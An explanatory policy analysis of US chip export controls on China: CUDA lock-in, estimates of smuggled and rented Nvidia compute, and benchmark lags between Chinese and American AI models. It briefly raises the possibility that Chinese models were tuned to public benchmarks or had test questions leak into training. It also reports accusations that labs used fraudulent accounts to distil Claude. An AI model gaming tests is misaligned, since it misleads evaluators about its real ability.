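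Huang's comparison with x86 and Arm, meant to show how long computing platforms last, only partly supports him. x86 lasted because companies and households owned decades of programs that ran on nothing else. AI models are much less tied to one platform because they use a fairly small set of operations and developers replace them often. Even x86 users have been able to switch. Apple began moving its Macs to Arm in 2020, and Amazon now rents out Arm servers in large numbers. Both designs are still widely used, and many programmers support both, as Chinese AI developers are starting to do with CUDA and CANN.

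CUDA is harder to replace outside AI models. Scientists and engineers use it to simulate molecules, fluids and much else, often with specialised libraries that took Nvidia many years to build. A Chinese laboratory that depends on them would find it very hard to move to Ascend.

### What would the United States lose?

If Chinese developers left its software, Nvidia would lose sales and some of its power to charge high prices. It is less clear what the United States would lose. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who owns Nvidia shares, says he thinks Huang confuses the company's loss with the country's. He considers it far more important who has powerful AI than whose chips it runs on.

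That seems right for the most dangerous uses of AI. A Chinese model that could break into American computers would be no safer running on an Nvidia chip, as Huang conceded to Patel.

Still, America benefits when Chinese programmers use CUDA, because they publish a great deal of free software that anyone with an Nvidia chip can use. The release of DeepSeek's V4 included a new kernel called MegaMoE, which lets chips calculate and exchange data at the same time. Within a week, MegaMoE and some other tuning had tripled the throughput of Nvidia's B300 chips in one of SemiAnalysis's tests. American cloud companies thus got much more out of chips they already owned, largely because of DeepSeek's engineers in Hangzhou. If DeepSeek releases its next such improvement only for Ascend, Americans will have to wait until someone rewrites it for Nvidia's chips.

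This would be a modest loss as long as Chinese developers keep publishing their methods, because American engineers can copy them even if they can't use the code. The loss would be larger if China's best programmers stopped thinking about Nvidia's chips altogether.

Some American companies would benefit from a weaker CUDA. AMD, Google and Amazon all struggle with how much AI software is written for Nvidia chips. A team at Peking University developed TileLang, which DeepSeek now promotes as a way to become independent of Nvidia. TileLang also works on AMD's chips, and AMD's engineers used it as they rushed to get V4 running properly.

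## How much Nvidia computing power reaches China despite the controls?

Chinese companies probably get about half of their AI computing power from Nvidia chips smuggled into China or rented abroad. The two most recent detailed estimates put the smuggled chips at the equivalent of 450,000 to 660,000 H200s by the end of 2025, but the true number could be less than half or more than twice that. Rented chips add roughly another million. Renting was generally legal until the November 2026 rule, so only the smuggled chips are evidence that the United States failed to enforce its controls.

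### How many chips is 1.5 gigawatts?

The highest estimate of smuggling comes from SemiAnalysis. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, excluding the weakened chips that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeated the figure on 4 December and published some supporting trade statistics. The figure comes from a database that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't check the calculation.

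Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts the gigawatts into a number of chips by assuming 1,000 watts per chip, about what one Blackwell chip draws by itself. But a working system also needs power for ordinary processors, networking and cooling. An H100 server with eight chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and Nvidia's first Blackwell rack draws about 2 kilowatts per chip.

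| What the 1.5 gigawatts might consist of | Number of chips | Computing power in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips and their servers | 1.15 million | 1.15 million |
| Half the power for Hoppers, half for Blackwells, with servers | 950,000 | 1.4 million |
| Blackwell chips and their servers | 750,000 | 1.7 million |
| Blackwell chips alone | 1.5 million | 3.5 million |

A million chips is a reasonable guess. Figures from one of the largest smuggling cases lead to a similar number. The case involves about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* Epoch AI thinks those servers held about 80,000 chips. At that ratio of chips to power, 1.5 gigawatts would power at most 1.2 million chips.

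### What trade statistics show

When one country exports a server to another, both should record it. Nanos and colleagues found that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records exporting to China.

Much of the gap could have innocent causes. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where it was made. If a Taiwanese factory sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, who resells it to Shanghai, Taiwan counts an export to Singapore and China counts an import from Taiwan. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which the United States doesn't restrict. Even licensed H200s would widen the gap, because they come from Taiwan but have to pass through the United States for inspection.

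The price per server is better evidence. The Malaysian and Indonesian shipments averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, according to Nanos and colleagues. This is more than the average for servers sent to the United States, and most of the increase in the average came in 2026. Ordinary servers usually cost tens of thousands of dollars at most. If they cost $15,000 and AI servers cost $450,000, nearly nine in ten of the units would have to be AI servers to bring the average to $400,000. Servers with eight of Nvidia's legal RTX Pro 5500 cards can't easily explain the average either, since the eight cards together list for less than $100,000. The average could still mislead if customs officers sometimes count a whole rack as one unit.

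Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in the 2026 statistics and say much of it went directly into China. If all $11 billion went on eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, and all of them reached China, that would be 220,000 chips, equivalent to between 220,000 and 500,000 H200s. They believe even more chips reach China from the United States.

Epoch AI made a narrower comparison in Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $400,000 a server, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 8,000 servers, containing 64,000 chips. Differences in how the two countries record goods could explain some of the gap.

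### Estimates from smuggling cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways. One starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips with the computing power of 282,000 H200s. Epoch AI assumed that these cases cover roughly a quarter of all diversion, partly because investigators find similar shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud. After allowing for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, it estimated that the equivalent of 530,000 H200s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

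The other method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, then adds some for buyers who don't use them. This gives 700,000, and combining the two methods gives 660,000. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the top of each method's range is about ten times the bottom.

The estimate of smuggling depends most on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI considered rates from 10% to 80%, and the lowest implies eight times as much smuggling as the highest.

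The list of known cases is also less solid than its total suggests. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the computing power on it:

| Case | Chips allegedly diverted or missing | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000 | US prosecutors charged a co-founder in March 2026. The indictment explicitly traces $510 million of the $2.5 billion of servers to China. |
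| Megaspeed | 50,000 | Nvidia couldn't find the chips in late 2025 but later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. |
| Aperia | About 10,000 | The chief executive has pleaded not guilty in Singapore. |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | A plea deal indicates that the chips reached China. |

If Nvidia did find Megaspeed's chips, the total falls from 282,000 H200s to about 171,000. But newer allegations could raise it by more than that reduction. Two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, told The Information that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, worth at least $7.5 billion. (She isn't related to Jensen Huang.) Grunewald notes that some of these may be the same chips Megaspeed bought.

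Researchers can document far less from public records. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought in about six months. Kondi says this almost certainly understates the total. The Associated Press reported that Malaysia intercepted servers worth $12.2 million in October 2026 (*Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026).

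The next table compares the main estimates of smuggling. The two for 2025 are cumulative, and the last is converted from SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H200s | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H200s | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
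| SemiAnalysis | To late 2026 | 1.2 to 1.7 million H200s | Unpublished |

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) made the earliest of these estimates, and the next two draw on it, so the three confirm one another less than they seem to. The estimates also change a lot with new information. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of the Supermicro charges alone.

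SemiAnalysis's estimate is higher partly because it covers most of another year. Adding the 2026 trade figures to Epoch AI's total gives the equivalent of 0.9 to 1.2 million H200s, which just reaches the bottom of SemiAnalysis's range. So 1.5 gigawatts is plausible but on the high side, unless many more chips arrived by routes the Asian trade data don't cover.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

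Chinese companies probably get more computing power by renting chips than from smugglers. ChinaTalk estimated the sources of China's AI compute in the spring of 2026:

| Source | Equivalent in H200s | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% |

The estimate for renting ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk added up known data centres, most importantly one that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, and then allowed for undiscovered ones. None of the four big American cloud companies would tell it how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers. The total of 2.8 million is a little more credible than its parts, because a colleague who separately estimated how much computing power Chinese AI models need reached almost the same number. Grunewald has more recently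 estimated that smuggled and rented chips together make up "almost half" of China's AI compute.

Distance doesn't seem to prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs. The chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with one another, but they can be a long way from the engineers. ChinaTalk doubted that such runs were possible, because data takes time to travel between China and the data centre.

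ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an October 2026 South China Morning Post report that rented compute would grow from the equivalent of about 1 million H200s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The new US rule came out a month after that report, so the forecast is probably now too high.

Licensed sales have added much less. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026 under the policy that President Trump announced a year earlier. Smugglers probably brought in several times as many chips during that year.

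### What Nvidia said about smuggling

Nvidia said for years that it had seen "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In July 2025, the Financial Times, relying partly on contracts it had reviewed, reported that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in three months. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* quotes Nvidia's response that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition". The high prices in China suggest that many buyers disagree.

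Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admitted to House investigators on 1 December 2026 that some of Nvidia's chips had ended up in China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China.

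Huang said the diversion happened further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold its chips to server makers. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

### Do leaky controls help Nvidia's argument?

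Huang often cites the success of Chinese AI as evidence that the controls failed. But if ChinaTalk's estimates are roughly right, Chinese-made chips provide only about a third of China's AI compute, and nearly all the rest comes from Nvidia. China's progress is therefore weak evidence of how it would do without American chips. If the controls haven't slowed Chinese developers, that may be because they kept getting Nvidia chips, which is an argument for better enforcement.

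Export controls can have a large effect even when some chips are smuggled past them. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 480,000 H200s into China in 2025. Even if Chinese companies needed only half of the 3.4 million American chips they then requested from Washington, a year of smuggling at that rate would cover less than 30% of what they needed. Smuggled chips also cost more. Epoch AI estimates that they resell for perhaps 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged, so a company with a fixed budget can buy only half to two-thirds as many.

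The smuggling further supports Huang's premise that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips, but it weakens two of his other claims. Developers who use smuggled or rented Nvidia chips still use CUDA, so the controls have pushed fewer developers towards Huawei's software than you would expect from Nvidia's official sales to China. Nvidia has also lost less money than those sales imply, because it was paid for these chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, 1.5 gigawatts of servers would have cost up to $37 billion, and much of that would have gone to Nvidia as sales to other countries.

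Nvidia's defenders can fairly reply that the controls should be judged as they actually operate, since no government will ever stop all smuggling. A policy that would work only with perfect enforcement isn't a real alternative to selling the chips. But judging the controls this way also means counting the money Nvidia still earns from chips that end up with Chinese buyers, which makes the controls look less costly.

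The reply also applies only to smuggling. Renting accounts for 60–70% of the restricted computing power that Chinese companies get, depending on the smuggling estimate used, and Washington had left it legal. Tighter rules can affect renting quickly. Within about two weeks of the new rule, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

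Closing that route has drawbacks, however. Patel and colleagues point out that when Chinese developers rent chips abroad, American companies earn the profits, and the US government can monitor the work and cut off access. It can do neither with chips smuggled into China, so smuggling undermines the aims of the controls more than renting does.

Nobody knows how much smuggling the United States could prevent if it tried harder. Two companies account for most of the chips in the known cases, so closer checks on a few large buyers might have stopped many of them. But large schemes are the easiest to notice. If most smuggled chips travel in small, undetected batches, enforcement will be much harder.

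## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI models?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, but nobody can say with confidence by how many months. In 2026 the best Chinese models trailed the best publicly available American ones by two to eight months, depending on the test, a smaller gap than in 2023. But Chinese developers train their models with much less compute, and several have complained that they can't get enough chips. They have stayed close partly through clever engineering, but also by learning from American models and using American chips.

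### What would count as slowing?

The controls could widen the capability gap between American and Chinese models. They could also lead Chinese developers to do fewer or smaller training runs, serve fewer users, or pay more for the same result. Most of the public argument is about the capability gap because it is the easiest to measure. You take a Chinese model's score and look up when an American model first reached it.

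A small gap doesn't by itself show that the controls failed, because benchmark scores don't measure how large the gap would have been without the controls. A six-month gap is a success for the controls if Chinese developers would have drawn level by now with unlimited Nvidia chips, but if they would have been six months behind anyway, the controls achieved nothing.

Following is also easier than leading, because a developer who knows that a method works doesn't have to repeat the experiments that failed. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models. A follower can skip much of that work, so it can stay close to the leader with far fewer chips.

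Benchmarks also don't show how many copies of a model a country can run. If an American company has five times as many chips as a Chinese rival with an equally good model, it can serve five times as many customers, but the two models would get the same scores.

### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

The table shows the main measurements. Some compare Chinese models with American ones, and others compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. In 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and the best closed models were American, so the two comparisons are roughly equivalent.

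| Test | Period or Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | Average for 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Artificial Analysis, general ability | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, general ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
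| UK AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis, general ability | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days |
| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that American developers had made every model at the frontier since 2023. The Artificial Analysis figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used the company's Progress Index. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

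The lowest figure in the table, 64 days, slightly understates the Chinese lag. Raschka measured it on the day Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag then grew by a day every day, because no Chinese developer released a better open model. He also left out models that American companies have built but not released to the public, such as Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Those models probably make the true gap longer, which matters to anyone worried about what the two governments could do in a crisis.

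### Why the tests disagree

CAISI finds larger gaps than Artificial Analysis, partly because it uses tests that developers haven't seen. To compare models, CAISI assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, and converts them to a rating on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success.

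CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek's model at about 800. That 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

Most of the gap came from a few tests. The next table also includes GLM-5.2, by the Beijing company Zhipu, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). (Zhipu calls itself Z.ai abroad.)

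| Test | Public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths (OTIS-AIME) | Yes | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 78% | 44% | 42% |

The Chinese models come close on the public tests but fall far behind on the private one. Their developers may have tuned them for well-known tests, or the questions may have leaked into the training data. PortBench may also be harder, so that it separates good models from very good ones. Whatever the reason, public benchmarks make the Chinese models look better than they are at some kinds of work.

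Developers' own figures are more flattering still. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, though DeepSeek's technical paper put the lag at three to six months. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week later, British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

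CAISI isn't neutral, because it is part of the same department as BIS, which enforces the chip controls. But it chose its tests for V4 before seeing the results, and its finding fits what others have seen in practical work. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. No model was good enough to replace its staff, but open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks that the best closed models handled well, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

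Percentage estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI models are a worse guide than estimates in months. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3%.

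These numbers depend heavily on the scale. On CAISI's ratings, V4 was 37% below GPT-5.5. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every rating, V4 would be only 20% below, though neither model's abilities would have changed. On an easy test, both models score near 100%, so the gap almost disappears.

### Has the gap narrowed since 2022?

The gap between Chinese and US models has narrowed when measured in months. The 14-month maximum in Epoch AI's data is much longer than any lag measured in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar trend in hacking ability, where open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 were six to ten months behind and GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind. DW's claim that China was once "up to five years behind" is harder to support, but DW is right that the gap has shrunk.

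The narrowing looks less impressive when the gap is measured in points on Epoch AI's index of model ability. American models have been improving faster, by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A seven-month lag equals 3.5 points at the slower rate and about 8 at the faster one. In early 2026 Epoch AI found open-weight models only four months behind, but still 8 points behind, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Chinese developers are catching up with old American models sooner, but new American models are just as far ahead of them.

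These lags are imprecise because the index has an error of about three points either way for a typical model, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the current pace.

In SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. An American laboratory opens each era with a breakthrough, then others work out how it did it. They found that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. But they measured the time taken to match the first closed model of each era. By then the leaders have usually released something better, so the catch-up time can halve without open models ever matching the leaders.

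In the autumn of 2026 the evidence was mixed. Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer to the frontier at release than any other Chinese model in Raschka's comparison. In September Anthropic reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete software exploits by itself, an ability Anthropic had announced in its own Mythos Preview five months earlier (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Two congressional committees concluded in a joint report that China was no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their example was a lag of about five months, which is weak evidence against the old assumption of six. Epoch AI, which scored GLM-5.3 a little below Mythos Preview, still put the lag at six to seven months.

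Others expect the gap to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months because of export controls, still-maturing Chinese chip systems, and a crackdown on copying from American models.

### Less compute and smaller training runs

China's share of the world's AI compute is small. In a database of AI supercomputers that Epoch AI published in 2025, the United States had about 75% of total performance and China about 15%. The database covers only a minority of the world's AI chips and counts them by location, so China's share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. ChinaTalk estimates that in the spring of 2026, Chinese companies had access to compute equivalent to 2.8 million H200s, including those rented chips. Nvidia will make about that much compute every six or seven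 weeks in 2026, if Epoch AI's production estimate is right.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese training runs have also been smaller. Training compute is in units of 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

| Model | Release | Training compute | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 33 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 4 | 142 |
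| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 15 | 145 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4 | 145 |

Epoch AI calls its training compute estimates for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative, and American companies rarely publish enough to check them. The estimates for DeepSeek and Moonshot are more reliable because both companies describe their models in detail. Even if these estimates are far off, the leading American models of 2025 almost certainly used several times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones. Qwen3-Max, one of the larger Chinese runs, probably used less than GPT-4 did two and a half years earlier.

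Yet the extra compute didn't always help much. Three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, DeepSeek's R1 matched it with about an eighth of the compute. That supports Huang's view that algorithms matter more than chips, though it doesn't show where DeepSeek's algorithms and data came from.

Chinese training runs have grown since. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and training Meituan's LongCat 2.0 took about 10 of the units in the table. The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from training very large models, but they may have made them train fewer, or train them less often.

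### What Chinese developers say about chips

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's technical paper for V3.2, published in December 2025, said the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that the company planned to use more.

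Staff at other Chinese developers have made similar complaints:

- Moonshot's team told Reddit users in November 2025 that it trained on H800s, which were worse than the best American chips, and that it had fewer of them.
- Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research, while serving customers used up most of his own team's. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less.
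- Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, said at the same Beijing conference that the gap might actually be widening, despite the excitement about Chinese open models.

Chinese executives who say that chip shortages hold them back have some reason to exaggerate. A developer that is behind would rather blame its chips than its researchers, and complaining about scarcity may help it win subsidies or import permits. But a Chinese executive takes a political risk by saying American policy is working, and one who is raising money would normally prefer to sound confident.

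Chinese AI companies have acted as if chips were scarce. In February 2025, DeepSeek temporarily stopped taking new payments from API users because it was short of servers. In January 2026, Zhipu cut daily sales of new subscriptions to its coding service by 80%, and the next month it raised prices by at least 30%. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it charged about 12 times as much for output from the Pro version as for output from the smaller Flash version. DeepSeek said a shortage of high-end compute limited how many users it could serve with Pro, and that it expected to cut Pro's price once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in large numbers.

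The clearest case of a delay came in 2025, when DeepSeek missed a planned release date in May, mainly because it had tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, according to the Financial Times. Beijing had encouraged the attempt, so the export controls were only part of the cause.

Rationing doesn't by itself prove that the controls are responsible. Anthropic also put weekly limits on heavy users of Claude in 2025, though no export rule stopped it from buying chips. Chinese companies have less money than American ones. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Google's capital spending in 2025 alone was over $90 billion. So Chinese developers would have had less compute than American ones even without the controls.

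But some Chinese companies had money they couldn't spend. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that its capital spending for the year would be lower than planned because of the supply of AI chips. This is better evidence of a shortage than an engineer's complaint, because a company with cash and willing customers normally has good reason to build.

### Why are Chinese models still so close?

A simple calculation shows why the small gap needs explaining. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls as methods improve. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in January 2025 that it falls by a factor of about four a year. If so, it halves every six months, and a developer with half the leader's compute reaches the leader's current level in six months. In general, if a developer has 1/k of the leader's compute and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the lag is log k ÷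 log g years.

| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag if methods improve fourfold a year |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months |
| 5 times | 14 months |
| 8 times | 18 months |

The fivefold advantage in Epoch AI's supercomputer data would therefore imply a lag of 14 months, but the measured lags were mostly between two and eight months. National totals are only a rough guide to what one developer can use, and Amodei's factor is a guess. Still, Chinese developers have evidently found ways to do better than their share of chips would suggest.

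Chips that Chinese companies bought before the rules tightened partly explain their models' progress. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had about 10,000 A100s before October 2022. DeepSeek trained V3, the basis of R1, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence until October 2023. R1's success in January 2025 was therefore poor evidence that the controls had failed. Old purchases explain less of the progress in 2026, when, by ChinaTalk's estimate, all the chips that Chinese companies had ever legally imported provided only about 16% of their compute.

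Chinese developers got about half of their compute from chips abroad and smuggled chips. If they had been limited to domestic chips and legal imports, their lag would have been six months longer by the same formula.

The most disputed explanation is that Chinese models learn from American ones through distillation. A developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes much less computing power than discovering good answers by trial and error. It works especially well for skills such as writing code or using software tools, where a worked example shows each step.

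In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, The Decoder reported. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

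The number of exchanges suggests that distillation played a smaller role. Even if each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens (word fragments), they would total 34 billion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, about 450 times as many. Distilled answers therefore can't have replaced the main body of training text, or most of the compute spent on it. They could have mattered a lot in post-training, where a few billion well-chosen tokens can teach a model new skills. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look too few to explain its success, unless it had other sources that Anthropic couldn't see.

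The Decoder thought that Kimi K3's weak results in hacking tests supported the accusation that Moonshot had copied Claude. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, which would leave less to copy. In the government tests, Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on a target in all 41 attempts, while the best American models succeeded about 20 times. But GLM-5.3 was much better at building exploits soon afterwards, so Chinese developers can evidently acquire such skills in some other way.

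To the extent that Chinese models depend on American ones, a small gap is weaker evidence against the controls. A developer can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet, so distillation can help it stay close behind American companies but not overtake them. The developer would also fall further behind if American companies got better at blocking distillation. It would still need chips, too, to train its own model and run it for customers.

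### Did scarcity make Chinese companies more efficient?

Huang and many others argue that the controls forced Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently, and they are partly right. The H800 exchanged data with other chips at less than half the H100's speed. To compensate, DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, and wrote its own code so that the chips could calculate and exchange data at the same time. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process but easily cause errors in training. The final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks on 2,048 chips.

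Some of this ingenuity only made up for a handicap. A developer with H100s wouldn't have needed to give up 15% of each chip to deal with slow links. Engineers who spend months on such workarounds also have less time to improve the model itself.

Other methods save compute on any chip. DeepSeek's "latent attention", which it published in May 2024, compresses the data that a model stores about earlier parts of a conversation, so the model needs less memory for each user. Developers also have reasons to invent such methods when chips aren't scarce. American companies want to cut their costs too, and Google researchers did much of the early work on the mixture-of-experts design that most Chinese developers now use. The efficiency of the best American models is hard to judge because their makers keep the details secret.

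CAISI looked for an American model about as good as DeepSeek V4 Pro at a similar price and found only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Prices don't prove much about costs, because a company can sell at a loss. Still, if scarcity had given Chinese developers a large and lasting lead in efficiency, V4 should have been cheaper on almost every benchmark. In 2025, DeepSeek's models lagged American ones on cost as well as performance, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

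American companies can also use whatever Chinese developers publish, so a published method can't close a gap in compute. If a Chinese company with 100,000 chips publishes a method that halves the compute needed for training, an American company with 500,000 chips can use it too. Both companies' effective compute doubles. The American company still has five times as much, and its lead grows from the equivalent of 400,000 chips to 800,000.

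American companies benefit somewhat less from some of these techniques, since ways of coping with slow links between chips are less useful to a company with Nvidia's newest racks. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu publish a lot, while American companies keep most of their discoveries to themselves. If anything, this exchange of ideas favours the Americans, although some of their secrets get out through departing staff and their models' answers.

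So the controls probably made Chinese companies work harder on efficiency, without giving them a lasting advantage over American ones. Their efficiency also gives them more reason to want extra chips, since each chip now produces more.

### How long does a chip rule take to affect models?

A ban on new chips doesn't affect the ones a company already has. Liang expects an Nvidia chip to stay useful for five years, so A100s from 2021 may only now be wearing out, and H800s from 2023 could last until 2028. New chips also don't lead to new models right away, because a company has to install them, run experiments and then train a model for weeks or months.

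The effect therefore grows slowly. Suppose an American and a Chinese company have equal numbers of chips when a rule stops the Chinese company from buying more, and the American company then doubles its compute every year. After one year the American company has twice as much compute, which means a six-month lag by the earlier formula. After three years it has eight times as much, and the lag is 18 months. Anyone judging the rule after six months would conclude that it had little effect.

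In practice, Chinese companies kept getting chips, which delayed the effect further. They lost legal access to good training chips only in October 2023. Since developers usually need a year or more to turn new chips into finished models, the 2023 rule could hardly have affected Chinese models before late 2024. The ban on Blackwell chips, which American companies began installing in large numbers in 2025, would mostly affect models released from 2026 on.

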